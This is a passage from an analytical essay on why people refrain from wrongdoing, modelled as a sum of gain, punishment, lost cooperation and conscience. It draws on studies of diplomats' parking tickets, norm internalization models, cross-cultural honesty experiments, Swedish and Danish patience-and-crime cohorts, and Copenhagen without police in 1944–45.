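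In the sum G − qS − δL − m, the gain from a free parking space, G, stayed the same, while the expected punishment, qS, rose from zero to a level that mattered. Most of the diplomats who had ignored tickets for years stopped almost at once, so their internal penalty for illegal parking, m, must have been small. They responded to incentives much as a ruthless consequentialist would. But the Norwegians, Swedes and Japanese had left practically no tickets unpaid even before there was any punishment, when a purely selfish driver would have had no reason to hold back.

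Fisman and Miguel conclude that enforcement had a larger effect than differences in norms. That holds in their data, but the size of the effect depends on the penalty, and losing the plates was a serious and believable threat. In ordinary life, small offenses are often unlikely to be punished, so norms may matter more. According to the editorial *Dishonest Behavior, from Theory to Practice*, Mann and colleagues found that internal sanctions deterred minor, non-violent crimes more strongly than legal sanctions did in all five cultures they studied.

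### Whether anyone at home was watching

A parking ticket is less private than a die roll, because the city recorded the name of the car's owner. A foreign ministry could have found out about the tickets and punished the driver. The Norwegians' restraint would then have come from fear of their employer.

Fisman and Miguel found little sign of this. They searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, nearly all about the general problem rather than the country's own diplomats. Diplomats who broke the rules early in their posting didn't leave sooner than others. A former city commissioner who had dealt with the missions in the 1980s said they rarely, if ever, punished anyone for parking tickets. This doesn't settle the matter, because if diplomats feared punishment enough to obey the rules, there would be no cases to count. The Norwegian diplomats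 also had Norwegian colleagues who might notice an illegally parked car. The low numbers of violations may therefore reflect what a whole mission would tolerate rather than what each member would do alone.

Feelings about the host country may have mattered too. Countries that received American economic aid had roughly half as many unpaid tickets as similar countries that didn't. Fisman and Miguel attribute this to goodwill, which would fit Byrnes's claim that m depends on whether we see the victim as a friend. But a government that receives aid also has a practical reason not to annoy the donor, though the city never used its power to have unpaid fines deducted from aid.

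The study also followed individual diplomats over time, which the wallet and dice experiments could not do. Unpaid tickets became more frequent the longer diplomats stayed, and the proportional increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries. Diplomats from corrupt countries did not improve, as they should have if living in New York had taught them to respect American rules. Presumably some diplomats had learned, from experience or from colleagues, that nothing happened if they didn't pay.

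The increase was probably slower than the 8.4% per additional month that Fisman and Miguel report. Their calculation uses the logarithm of the number of months, which implies an increase of about 6% each time the length of stay doubles. On that reading, a diplomat from a country with Norway's score would have about 63% more unpaid tickets per month after two years than in the first month, compared with 22% more for a country with Nigeria's score. The first diplomat would still have very few unpaid tickets, having started near zero. The difference between the two groups was also no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with that diplomat's own earlier record.

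This looks like a restraint that weakens a little without disappearing. A learned penalty with nothing to support it should fade faster. In the earlier learning example, it lost almost nine-tenths of its strength after 20 unpunished offenses, which a commuter could commit in a month. But a driver who never parks illegally never learns that the offense goes unpunished, which may be part of why the Norwegians' clean record lasted.

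### How a norm becomes a person's own

Children don't start out with adult norms about sharing. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality* finds that young children are markedly selfish, and that some share less than several species of apes. Children everywhere seem to develop by meeting the norms around them, and these norms seem to differ everywhere. Many preschools, for example, press children to give up the toys they claim.

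*Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025) notes that large cultural differences are visible by middle childhood. As its title indicates, children can also change how they behave in an unfamiliar group, even after brief exposure to it. Adults may adjust similarly. Researchers who followed Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania found that camps kept differing in how much people contributed to a common pool, even though people constantly moved between them. This would make sense if newcomers adopted the local level of contribution.

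Diplomats, by contrast, seem to have kept their home country's habits abroad. *How we learn social norms* suggests why both can happen. People may internalize a norm by building it into their moral values, by following it because most people do, or by storing it as a default for when they are unsure how to act. A diplomat who thinks it wrong to block a hydrant will still think so in New York. One who avoids it because nobody does it in Oslo has less reason to avoid it once surrounded by diplomats who do it. A default should last only until the diplomat learns how things work in the new city.

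Gavrilets has proposed a mathematical model of how conduct and attitudes affect each other, which *Modelling social norms* describes. People weigh their material payoff against the discomfort of violating their own standards, the disapproval of peers, the wish to do what others do, and pressure from an authority. We can see how it works by keeping only the first two. Let x be the share of the time that a diplomat parks legally, and y the share that she thinks is right. Parking legally costs her c in money and trouble, and a measures how much it bothers her to miss her own standard:

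**u = −cx − ½a(x − y)²**

She is best off parking legally a fraction x = y − c/a of the time, where y is her own standard. If y = 1, c = 0.2 and a = 1, she parks legally 80% of the time. But in Gavrilets's model, people also shift their attitudes toward their conduct, because they dislike the mismatch. Suppose y moves a tenth of the way toward x each month. After one month her standard has dropped to 0.98, and after ten months it is 0.8 and she parks legally only 60% of the time. She never decided to become less honest, but each month's illegal parking made a little more of it acceptable to her the next month.

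A stronger conscience slows the decline. If a is 10 instead of 1, her standard falls a tenth as fast. Attitudes also move toward what other people do. If her standard moves a tenth of the way toward her colleagues' conduct each month, and they always park legally, it stops falling at 0.8. If they behave exactly as she does, it falls twice as fast as it would without them. The numbers are invented, but they suggest how a norm could survive in one mission abroad and collapse in another whose members arrived with the same values.

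Gross and De Dreu (2020) found something similar in the experiments in *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*. People differed in how willing they were to follow arbitrary rules that left them worse off, and those who followed such rules were also more honest. Working with others could lead people to cheat more and more, but pairs and groups with at least one strong rule-follower cheated together less often.

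In the full model, an authority can change people's attitudes as well as their behavior. Taking away license plates might therefore have made some diplomats believe in parking legally. Fisman and Miguel raised this possibility but couldn't test it, because the city never went back to ignoring the tickets.

### Why evolution might favor a taste for norms

A person who turns down a safe gain seems to be at a disadvantage, so how could such people have become common? Part of the answer may be that looking for safe gains takes time and attention. In the first section's example, one in twenty of a clerk's temptations was safe, and each safe one was worth 85. A clerk who could identify the safe ones perfectly would gain an average of 4.25 per temptation (85 ÷ 20). If examining each temptation took 5 worth of time and attention, she would lose 0.75 per temptation and do worse than a colleague who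 never thinks about stealing. This argument works only while judging temptations takes a lot of time and attention and safe gains are rare.

*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that when survival depends on sharing food, even selfish people should prefer partners who find sharing rewarding in itself, since such partners will keep sharing when nobody is checking. People who really care about the norm would then get the best partners. But motives are invisible and anyone can claim to have good ones, so any signal of good motives has to be burdensome enough to deter impostors.

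Competition between groups may also help people evolve to internalize norms. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* summarizes a model by Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in which this capacity evolves under a wide range of conditions when groups must cooperate to survive harsh environments or conflicts with their neighbors. In a simplified example, there are two groups of 16 people. Everyone who has internalized a norm of helping gives up 1 unit of payoff to help, and each helper adds 0.5 units to the payoff of every group member.

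| | Helpers | Payoff to each helper | Payoff to each non-helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12 of 16 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 |
| Group B | 4 of 16 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 |
| Average across both groups | 16 of 32 | 4 | 3 |

Helpers do worse than the people who exploit them within each group, but better on average across both groups, because most helpers live with other helpers. If payoffs determine how many children people have, helping will spread in the next generation. But if each group has eight helpers, every helper gets 3 and every non-helper gets 4, and helping declines. The spread of helping therefore depends on helpers being concentrated in some groups, and migration tends to even out their numbers.

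*Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* adds a struggle over the proceeds. In each round, group members first decide whether to contribute to a joint project. Pairs then fight over shares of what the group produces, and winning or losing changes a person's rank, which affects their later decisions. People choose whatever maximizes a function in which cooperating has value in itself, and how much value depends on their ability to internalize the norm. That ability evolves according to the payoffs people actually receive, so enjoying cooperation gives them no direct advantage. The simulated societies began as egalitarian and ended up cooperative but hierarchical, which suggests that internalized norms can make people work together without making the result fair.

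*Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* (2024) extends Gavrilets and Richerson's model to people who differ in how they respond to two kinds of social norm. The simulated people live in groups of 16 and face more than 40 rounds of conflict between individual and group interests in a lifetime. Such simulations can show that a taste for norms could evolve under certain assumptions, but not that it evolved that way in humans.

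### How much societies differ

The diplomats could still worry about what their colleagues thought. Gaechter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*, removed that worry by having 2,568 students in 23 countries roll a die in private. They compared the results with an index of rule-breaking they built from national data on corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. Students from countries with less rule-breaking were more honest about their rolls.

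The index uses data from 2003, when the participants were too young to have influenced it, so their own dishonesty can't have produced the national figures. Growing up among people who cheat may have weakened their honesty, or some older feature of a society might have made both its institutions and its children less honest. Gaechter and Schulz think that institutions and values probably shape each other. The diplomats shared an environment but weren't fully private, while the students had privacy but lived in different environments, so each study partly makes up for the other's weakness. In both studies, people from more law-abiding societies restrained themselves more when they faced no legal penalty.

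National averages can also hide differences in how people cheat. *Dishonest Behavior, from Theory to Practice* describes a study by Andrighetto and colleagues in which Swedes and Italians paid a similar share of their taxes on average. Italians were more likely to slightly underreport their income, whereas Swedes tended to be either completely honest or completely dishonest. Perhaps the Italians had learned that a little evasion is normal, while the Swedes had learned that any evasion makes a person a cheat.

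Researchers have also run dictator games in small societies of hunters, herders and farmers. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier work by Joseph Henrich and others, which found that people in societies with few ties to the world market tend to give less. They aren't necessarily less generous in daily life. The Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa give relatively little in these games but share constantly at home, where people can see who is giving and who needs help. A norm about sharing meat with relatives may not apply to a stranger's money.

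The Ik, a people in the mountains of northeastern Uganda, once seemed to show that culture could make people almost entirely selfish. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied them between 1964 and 1967 and described them as a loveless people who abandoned their children. He was so repelled that he recommended rounding them up and scattering them across Uganda in groups of about ten, to destroy their culture. His book, *The Mountain People* (1972), became widely known, and the biologist Richard Dawkins cited the Ik's selfishness as an example of how much cultures can differ.

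Turnbull had arrived just before a severe famine, during which several children and old people he knew died. When Townsend lived among the Ik in 2016, she found people who regularly shared food, clothing and money, and who said that sharing mattered most in the hungry season. Townsend and colleagues also ran dictator games with 120 adults, who each received about a day's wage. In the plain version, people gave away 23.3% on average. The average in 17 comparable studies from other societies was 35.4%, and the researchers calculated that a new study's average should fall between 18.9% and 51.9%. The Ik average is within that range, but this is weak evidence that they are as generous as other peoples, because the range is wide and only 30 people played the plain version. Still, people with no generosity would not have given nearly a quarter of a day's wage to someone who would never know who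 they were.

The Ik give reasons for sharing that correspond to different terms in the sum. One man described lost cooperation, L, when he explained that if you keep your whole granary to yourself, it will still run out in the hungry season, and then nobody will share with you. Many Ik also believe in earth spirits that see what people do. When the researchers asked 60 players whether these spirits cause trouble for those who don't share, 46 said yes. Believing this raises q and S even when no other person is around. Reminding players of the spirits or telling them that the recipient was in need made no clear difference alone, but doing both increased giving.

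Townsend and colleagues conclude that starvation had left the Ik of the 1960s physically unable to cooperate, and that their norms returned once they had food to share. It would be equally fair to say that restraint gives way when the gain is great enough. When keeping food means survival, very few people's m is large enough to outweigh that gain, whatever their culture admires.

### Whether norms need an inborn drive

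This evidence shows that people learn what their norms require, but it doesn't explain why they care about them. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes credits Approval Reward, which he says can lead up to 99% of people to keep a norm and punish the few who undermine it. He thinks no set of checks and balances could work without this, because someone has to hold the enforcers to the rules too. He points out that a deeply corrupt country doesn't turn into Switzerland when outsiders give it a good constitution. The parking study supports him, since the diplomats' conduct varied with their country of origin for years after they had moved to a different legal system.

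Byrnes developed the argument in an exchange with Matthew Barnett, who thought culture explained much more of why most people aren't ruthless. Barnett pointed out that nobody is born with property rights or contracts. Societies arrived at them by trial and error because they helped people cooperate, and people became attached to them only later. If cheating began to benefit people reliably, he expected it to spread and become normal, as he thought was already happening with students who let ChatGPT do their homework. Byrnes replied that these weren't really competing explanations, because the inborn drive he has in mind is a drive to fit in with whatever one's culture admires.

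This reply shows that the two can coexist, but not that the drive is necessary. The diplomats provide some evidence for each man. Barnett's view explains the missions that parked illegally when there was no penalty and stopped when there was one. It explains less well why other missions obeyed the rules for five years with nothing to gain, unless habit or fear of their own governments held them back.

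In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Cecilia Heyes challenges the claim that humans genetically inherit mental mechanisms specialized for rules. She thinks a cultural account fits the evidence better, and she defines norms by what people do when they comply, enforce and comment on one another's behavior. Emotion Researcher describes the kind of norm system she disputes. Byrnes's more modest proposal needs an inborn reward for being liked and an ordinary ability to learn what other people like, but no mechanism devoted to rules. Approval Reward could therefore exist even if Heyes is right about specialized mechanisms.

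Learning alone also doesn't fully explain why people follow norms. Gavrilets and Richerson assume that people can learn norms by reinforcement, but this learning can't begin unless disapproval already hurts or approval already pleases. If disapproval hurt only because children learn that it comes before a lost meal or a smack, it should stop hurting once they are grown up, independent and unobserved. Psychopathic people usually know the rules but often don't follow them, which also suggests that people need some motive beyond knowing the rules. Gross and De Dreu's finding that people differ in their willingness to follow pointless rules supports the same conclusion, though upbringing could explain those differences too.

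Norms seem to be a separate explanation for what people refuse to do, but probably not for why they have scruples at all. Some inborn social motive seems necessary, though it is much less certain whether that motive is sympathy, fear of exclusion, a desire for approval or a mixture. One commenter on Byrnes's post offered some evidence for approval. He had deliberately replaced the imagined person whose approval he wanted with a fictional character of his choosing, and said that he then began to feel proud of acting selfishly, which had almost never happened before. This is one man's account of his own mind, but it is what we would expect if pride depends on who we imagine is watching.

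If people can adopt almost any norm, they can also adopt cruel ones. Suppose a young man's sympathy for an outsider counts 30 against hurting him, but everyone he admires regards hurting outsiders as brave, and the pride counts 50 in favor. His m is 30 − 50 = −20, so he will do it even if he gains nothing. His friends may also despise him if he refuses, so the risk of losing their cooperation also favors cruelty. He may be honest with money, loyal to his friends and willing to die for them. A Norwegian diplomat avoids blocking a hydrant because he is willing to follow a norm even against his own interest. The same willingness would make the young man more dangerous than a selfish man, who would hurt the outsider only if he gained something by it.

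## Patient and impatient teenagers

In the sum G − qS − δL − m, the weight a person gives to the future, δ, affects different wrongs in opposite ways. This complicates a simpler explanation, that many people may avoid serious wrongdoing just because they don't look far enough ahead to see how they could benefit. If that were the reason, people who do look ahead should behave worse.

### Petty theft and long schemes

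For the clerk in the first section, who had no conscience, stealing 100 from the till was worth −50 when δ was 0.5 and +30 when δ was 0.1.

Suppose the clerk could also spend years gaining control of the firm's accounts. The effort counts as a loss of 100 now. Much later the plan brings in 1,000, minus an expected punishment of 200, so the clerk values it at 800δ − 100.

| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
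| Stealing from the till | −50 | +30 |
| Taking over the accounts | +300 | −20 |

The patient clerk goes after only the accounts, and the impatient clerk goes after only the till. A clerk with a δ between 0.125 and 0.25 would go after both.

A clerk who cares about the future still has to think of the scheme. With five options at every step, there are 125 possible three-step plans and nearly 10 million ten-step plans. Nobody can examine them all, and much of the time people act from habit without searching. A quick way to shorten the search is to drop any line of thought that begins badly. The scheme begins with a loss of 100, so a clerk who searched this way would never get as far as the 800, however patient they were.

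### The Swedish cohort

Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues (2014), in *Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior*, tested whether impatient children grow up to commit more crime. The paper later appeared in a journal as *Time Discounting and Criminal Behavior*. They used a 1966 survey of children born in the Stockholm area in 1953. Nearly every school took part, and about 9% of the children were absent that day, which left 13,606. At age 13, the children said whether they would rather have 900 kronor now or 9,000 in five years (about $140 or $1,400, in 2013 prices). They could answer "certainly" or "probably" for either amount, or say they couldn't choose.

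Choosing the 9,000 doesn't take much patience. To find the two amounts equally attractive, a child would have to value money five years away at a tenth of its value today, a δ of 0.1 over five years, or about 0.63 per year. Even so, 13% of the children preferred the 900, and about half of those were certain of their choice.

The researchers then looked up criminal convictions between the ages of 15 and 31. They concentrated on the 6,749 boys who had answered the question, since men commit most crime. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group and the boys who certainly wanted the money now.

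| Answer at age 13 | Any conviction | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 900 now | −10.4 | −7.8 | −3.5 |
| Cannot choose | −7.2 | −5.8 | −3.4 |
| Probably 9,000 later | −9.4 | −6.7 | −3.3 |
| Certainly 9,000 later | −9.3 | −6.7 | −2.1 |
| Rate among all boys | 29.1% | 14.5% | 6.6% |

These differences are adjusted for the boys' scores on a spatial reasoning test and for their parents' education, income and age. Leaving out the test scores or the parents' education and income changed the results little. The link with violent crime was less certain, and the last figure in that column is not statistically significant.

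Åkerlund and colleagues say that the most patient boys were 32% less likely to have a conviction, but they get this figure by dividing the gap of 9.3 percentage points by the 29.1% conviction rate among all boys. If 6% of the boys certainly wanted the money now, as in the whole sample, the adjusted conviction rate among those boys was about 38%, and the most patient boys were about a quarter less likely than them to have a conviction.

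Impatient boys might also be easier to catch. To check this, the researchers used the records of local child welfare committees, which also heard about offenses from parents, schools, neighbors and shopkeepers. On average, 21.3% of boys appeared in these records for any offense, and the most patient boys were 4.9 percentage points less likely to appear. Patience predicted whether a boy committed any crime better than it predicted how many he committed. Åkerlund and colleagues suggest that stigma matters less once someone has a criminal way of life. In the sum, such a person has already lost much of the cooperation that L represents.

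So the more patient teenagers behaved better, but this doesn't show that they had more conscience. If all the boys had been entirely selfish and differed only in δ, the impatient ones would still have committed more petty crime.

The pattern of answers is harder to explain. If their answers are taken literally, boys who "probably" wanted the 900 also valued money five years away at less than a tenth of its amount, yet they had no more convictions than the patient boys. Åkerlund and colleagues suggest that only extreme impatience matters, and that the boys who were certain had the lowest δ. But those boys could have been certain for another reason, such as a belief that adults don't keep promises for five years. The money was also imaginary, so a boy who wanted adults to think well of him could give the sensible answer without giving up any money. Some of the boys who were certain may not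 have cared what adults thought, and that alone could have led to crime.

### Patience with real money

Epper, Fehr and colleagues, in *Preferences predict who commits crime among young men*, used real payments instead. In 2018 they invited a random sample of Danes aged 18 and 19 to an online experiment. In one choice, participants could take 250 kroner (about $40) in eight weeks, or leave some of it for another eight weeks and earn 2.4% interest. Other choices measured their willingness to gamble and to give money to another person. The researchers linked the answers of 2,254 men to official records. Of these men, 13.4% had a conviction for an offense committed between the ages of 15 and 20, not counting traffic offenses.

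The next table shows roughly how many percentage points the chance of a conviction changed from the lowest- to the highest-ranked man on each measure. The full controls include school grades, self-control and family background.

| | No controls | Full controls | Full controls, offenses at 19–20 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | +10.9 | +7.9 | +4.9 |
| Impatience | +8.9 | +5.0 | +2.2 (not significant) |
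| Altruism | −7.0 | −2.5 (not significant) | −2.4 (not significant) |

The last column matters because the men took part at 18 or 19, after many of the offenses, so a conviction could have made a man impatient by ruining his prospects. For later offenses, the link with impatience was too weak to distinguish from chance, although the data are also consistent with an effect of 5 points. The Swedish study is stronger on this point because it measured patience before most of the boys could have had a criminal record.

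Risk tolerance predicted crime better than impatience did. The sum leaves out risk tolerance, because a 10% chance of losing 500 counts the same as a certain loss of 50. A cautious person might dislike that gamble as much as a certain loss of 120, and so leave the 100 in the till. Some people may therefore obey the law because they fear a small chance of disaster, without having any more conscience or foresight than a thief.

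The weak result for altruism is only slight evidence against the view that concern for others restrains people. Epper and colleagues measured altruism with dictator games. People give much of what they give in those games because they know a researcher is asking, so the games are a poor measure of how bad someone would feel about robbing another person.

Impatience and risk tolerance predicted property crime, while poor self-control predicted violent, drug and sexual offenses. This makes sense if thieves often weigh what they could gain and lose. Someone who hits a person in a rage probably hasn't thought about the prison sentence at all, rather than having considered it and given it little weight.

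### Impatience among offenders

*Value preference in forensic population* (Sebalo, Darashkevich et al., 2025) reviewed 25 studies of adults with criminal convictions. Nine compared offenders with other people, and most found offenders more impatient. In a New Zealand study, people without convictions thought $2,520 in a year was as good as $1,000 now, on average, while offenders wanted $8,183. These answers imply a δ of about 0.40 for people without convictions and 0.12 for offenders. If the clerk loses cooperation a year after stealing from the till, the theft is worth about −29 with a δ of 0.40 and +26 with a δ of 0.12.

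That gap is larger than usual. Sebalo and colleagues describe the link between impatience and crime as small to moderate, and they found little reliable evidence of a link with violence in particular. The two studies that followed people over time had different results. Among 411 British men followed from age 18 to 56, those who preferred a smaller sum right away to a larger one later had slightly more convictions. Among Dutch parolees with drug or alcohol problems, impatience didn't predict new offenses, but the follow-up averaged only 14 months.

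Crime may also make people impatient. Sebalo and colleagues describe a study of students in which impatience predicted property crime a year later. It didn't predict violence, but violence predicted impatience a year later. People can also become more patient. Prisoners who watched someone choose larger, later rewards chose them more often themselves for up to a month. So δ isn't simply fixed at birth.

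If offenders care little about the future, longer sentences should have little effect on them. If the clerk discounts punishment as well as lost cooperation, theft is worth 100 − δ(qS + L). With a δ of 0.1, doubling the punishment from 500 to 1,000 lowers the value of theft only from +75 to +70. Åkerlund and colleagues cite a study by Lee and McCrary of young people in Florida, where penalties rise sharply at 18 but offending falls only a little. Perhaps some teenagers didn't know about the harsher penalties, or never expected to be caught.

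### Whether intelligence makes people more ruthless

In the Swedish cohort, 11.8% of boys with at least average scores on the reasoning test had a conviction for property crime, compared with 18.5% of those who scored lower, even though more intelligent people should be better at finding wrongs they can profit from. Åkerlund and colleagues found that the link between patience and crime was about a third as strong as the link between intelligence and crime.

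Intelligent boys might have less need to steal because they can earn more legally. They may also see more clearly what they would lose if friends and employers stopped trusting them, or they may be better at not getting caught. Conviction records can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the last would make the boys more like ruthless consequentialists.

Åkerlund and colleagues also conclude that patience matters more for less intelligent boys, but their figures only partly support this. For property crime, the gap between the most patient and most impatient boys was 8.2 percentage points in the lower-scoring group and 4.6 in the higher-scoring one, but the difference between these two gaps could easily be due to chance. For crime of any kind, the gaps were almost identical, at 9.0 and 9.1 points.

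In lawful careers, patience seems to help able people most. *Time preferences and lifetime outcomes* (Golsteyn, Grönqvist and Lindahl, 2013) followed children from the same survey for more than four decades. Impatient children did worse at school and later had poorer health and lower incomes, and high-ability children gained significantly more from patience than others. A patient, able person therefore has a lot to lose by stealing. When Åkerlund and colleagues took years of schooling into account, the 9.3-point gap in convictions fell to 5.2 points. Patience may keep some boys out of court by keeping them in school, although boys who get into trouble may also leave school early.

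Foresight alone is probably too weak to make most people behave well. To explain why evolution gave humans a desire for approval, Byrnes compares that desire with pain. People who can't feel pain are often very careless about injuries, even when they know the damage will harm them later. He thinks people would similarly neglect their reputation if they had to work out its benefits each time. People who want approval for its own sake protect their reputation even when they haven't thought about the consequences.

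### What keeps people working on a long plan

The patience studies assume that people put up with something unpleasant now because they value a later reward. Byrnes doubts that most long plans work this way. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he gives the example of someone saving to buy a car in three months. He thinks the person usually enjoys saving already, even though it looks like a sacrifice, because they feel proud of the plan and tell their friends how it is going, or imagine telling them. He explains the future doctor's attendance at chemistry class the same way.

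Byrnes also uses people's suspicion of unusual plans as evidence. Some people take a high-paying job so they can give much of the money to charity, which supporters call "earning to give". He says people who first hear of this usually assume the person is lying and really wants the money and status. He thinks the practice became more common because a community formed that admired it.

If he is right, pride can substitute for patience. Suppose a plan takes 5 units of effort every month but also brings 8 units of pride. The person is 3 ahead each month and needs no special patience. A secret fraud that nobody would admire takes the same effort but brings no pride, so only the thought of the final payoff can keep the person going.

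Commenters doubted that approval was necessary. One suggested that people simply learn to value progress toward a goal, and gave the example of their own aging parents, who had taken up exercise only partly for their child's approval. Another complained that if approval can explain saving for a car, it can explain almost anything, and asked what the theory predicts that its rivals do not.

The actor-critic arrangement from the first section shows how a plan could be rewarding without an audience. Suppose the student's critic assigns a value of 100 to becoming a doctor and estimates her chances at 20%, so her prospects are worth 20. Enrolling in chemistry raises her chances to 22%. Her prospects are now worth 22, and she gets an immediate signal of +2 because things are going better than expected. If the effort of the class subtracts only 1, she has enough reason to go.

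This doesn't explain why she values being a doctor at 100, since she has never been one. She might expect money, interesting work or the gratitude of patients, and she might also expect people to admire her. Approval could therefore strongly influence her choice of goal even if she doesn't need it at every step.

This is consistent with Byrnes's own general rule that people do something either because a reward has regularly followed it within about a second, or because they have a further goal explicitly in mind. A student who thinks about becoming a doctor as she enrolls fits the second description. Byrnes agrees that other drives can lead to plans, and mentions a hungry person who gets in the car to buy food despite being embarrassed about it. But that plan lasts about an hour, whereas medical training takes years. His claim is more plausible for plans that are too long for anyone to keep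 the goal constantly in mind.

Secret plans would be a good test of whether people need approval to keep going. If they do, they should abandon plans they can't tell anyone about much sooner than equally difficult plans that their friends admire. Imagined approval complicates the test, because someone planning a fraud could picture an accomplice, or a favorite film villain, being impressed.

### Patient schemes for power

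Crime registers reveal very little about people who spend years working toward power at others' expense. They list only people who were caught, and much callous behavior is legal. The Swedish records also stop at age 31, before most people have had time to gain control of a company or a ministry.

Some studies that Sebalo and colleagues discuss suggest that patience can serve bad aims. Among 146 recently released American prisoners, the impatient ones had more "reactive" criminal thinking, which is hasty and emotional. Impatience was not linked to "proactive" criminal thinking, which is calculating and directed at a goal. In another American study, people with no criminal record but strong aggressive or sadistic traits were more willing than others to give up doing a little harm now to do more later, which suggests that they treated harm as a reward.

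Callous people aren't always impatient either. One experiment found that psychopathic prisoners with little anxiety chose the smaller, quicker reward less often than similarly calm prisoners without psychopathy, though only when the rewards were real. Sebalo and colleagues rated this study the weakest of the 25 studies they rated. A more recent study of 49 prisoners found no direct link between psychopathy and impatience.

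Such people may not need anyone's admiration to keep going. Byrnes thinks the desire for prestige comes mostly from Approval Reward and is very weak in a typical sociopath, but the desire to dominate others comes from a separate drive, which may be strong in some sociopaths. Every small gain in control would then be immediately rewarding, even if the plan had to stay secret. He mentions a former boss he considers a high-functioning sociopath, who now runs research at a major American university and sometimes holds powerful government posts. That label is Byrnes's own opinion, and the example does not show how common such careers are.

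Even so, callousness and long-term planning may rarely occur together. In the strictest studies, about 1.2% of adults are psychopathic. If one in twenty adults (a guess) could plan and wait for years, and patience were unrelated to callousness, six in every 10,000 adults would be both psychopathic and patient. Short planning horizons could then explain why most callous people never attempt anything grand, but a country with 10 million adults would still have 6,000 who might.

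## Cities without police

Most people rarely get a good chance to commit a serious crime and escape punishment. If lack of opportunity keeps them honest, many ordinary people should start committing crimes when the police disappear from a whole city. In the sum G − qS − δL − m, the disappearance lowers the chance of detection (q) and the punishment (S) for everyone at once, while people keep whatever conscience they had and still have friends and neighbors to lose.

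### Copenhagen, 1944–45

On 19 September 1944, the German occupiers of Denmark dissolved the Danish police and deported about 2,000 officers. The police didn't return until after the German surrender in May 1945. In *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months without Police"), Trolle (1945) described this period as he saw it from the public prosecutor's office in Copenhagen. For the first five weeks, the city had almost no law enforcement except German patrols, which brought in a few criminals. In late October, the city set up a guard corps of untrained men, who could arrest people caught in the act but didn't investigate crimes.

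Theft rose at once. Insurers told Trolle that daily claims had risen to three times the 1943 level, then fallen to about twice that level within three or four weeks. Thieves became bolder and emptied whole apartments. Burglars took two typewriters from one businessman and came back the next night for two more. Robbery increased much more than theft.

| Period | Robberies in Copenhagen | Clearly political robberies |
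|---|---|---|
| 1943, monthly average | about 10 | not given |
| November 1944 | about 100 | not given |
| January 1945 | 206 | about 50 |
| February 1945 | 219 | about 60 |
| March 1945 | 161 | about 60 |
| April 1945 | 96 | about 40 |

Excluding political cases, February had about 160 robberies, 16 times the monthly average for 1943. The missing police can't explain the whole increase. Copenhagen had only 10 robberies in all of 1939, so robbery had already increased tenfold by 1943, while the police were still there. By 1944 weapons were easy to find, many people were poorer, and the Germans were secretly buying stolen goods. Bak, in *Forråelsen*, a history of crime in wartime Denmark, warns that there are no statistics on reported crime for 1944 and 1945. The Germans also deported more than 400 people they considered "asocial" or habitual criminals, which may have limited the increase.

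Other crimes changed much less. Trolle noticed no rise in non-political murders. Rumors spread that men were attacking women at night, but hospitals admitted very few rape victims, and Bak found no evidence of a wave of rapes. Drivers obeyed the traffic laws, shops closed on time, and most shopkeepers kept to the maximum prices.

Trolle noticed that crimes rose most when offenders could hope to hide their identity. Embezzlement, where the victim nearly always knows who took the money, didn't seem to increase. People also told lies that nobody could disprove. Before September, a household that reported its ration coupons lost got new ones but usually paid a fine of about the old coupons' black-market price. Once nobody could collect the fines, reports of lost coupons rose sixfold. Any household could try this, so some who did were probably not regular criminals. The authorities responded by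 withholding the new coupons until the household paid.

Trolle concluded that social order rests largely on people's respect for the law, not just on the physical power of the police. His evidence supports this only in part. Neighbors could easily see if someone broke the rules that people kept, so L was still high, and he says few people wanted a reputation for exploiting the situation. There was also still some punishment, since in the first weeks members of the public beat thieves or drenched them with water.

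The courts passed much harsher sentences, but Trolle thought this did little to make up for the smaller chance of getting caught. In 1943 the police had solved about 7,000 of 40,000 thefts, or 17.5%. If that share fell to 2% (a guess) and sentences doubled, the expected punishment for a theft would still fall by 77%, from 17.5% of the old sentence to 4%. Even with police, thieves had escaped in more than four out of five cases in 1943. Fear of arrest was therefore a fairly weak reason not to steal once, though a stronger one not to steal every week.

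### One night in Montreal

Montreal's police and firefighters went on strike on 7 October 1969. According to Press' *Police Strike in Montreal* (1969), a New Zealand newspaper report, 200 taxi drivers took advantage of the lack of police to attack a rival company that had the exclusive right to carry passengers from the airport. Several hundred young people joined them, and the crowd moved through the city, throwing stones and looting. Time magazine reported that other opportunists joined the crowd, which looted expensive shops and stormed a hotel, while burglars robbed homes in the suburbs. A doctor shot and killed one of the burglars in the doctor's home.

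The disorder lasted about 16 hours. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* lists one police officer killed, about 30 people injured, more than 100 arrests and about $2 million in damage. The disorder ended after the government called in the army and passed a law ordering the police back to work.

Montreal had more than a million inhabitants, so the taxi drivers and the young people who first joined them made up less than 0.1% of the city. Even if 5,000 people eventually took part, more than 99% did not. The trouble began with men who had a long-standing grievance, rather than with ordinary citizens taking the chance to steal.

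### Two blackouts in New York

New York lost power for up to 13 hours on 9 November 1965, and for about 25 hours from the evening of 13 July 1977. The police were on duty both times, but they couldn't watch a dark city of more than seven million people. There was very little looting in 1965. In 1977, looters and vandals hit about 1,600 shops, there were more than 1,000 fires, and the police made about 3,800 arrests, roughly one for every 2,000 New Yorkers. Even if ten times as many people looted as were arrested, they were only about half a percent of the city, though the share must have been much higher in the poor neighborhoods where most of the looting happened.

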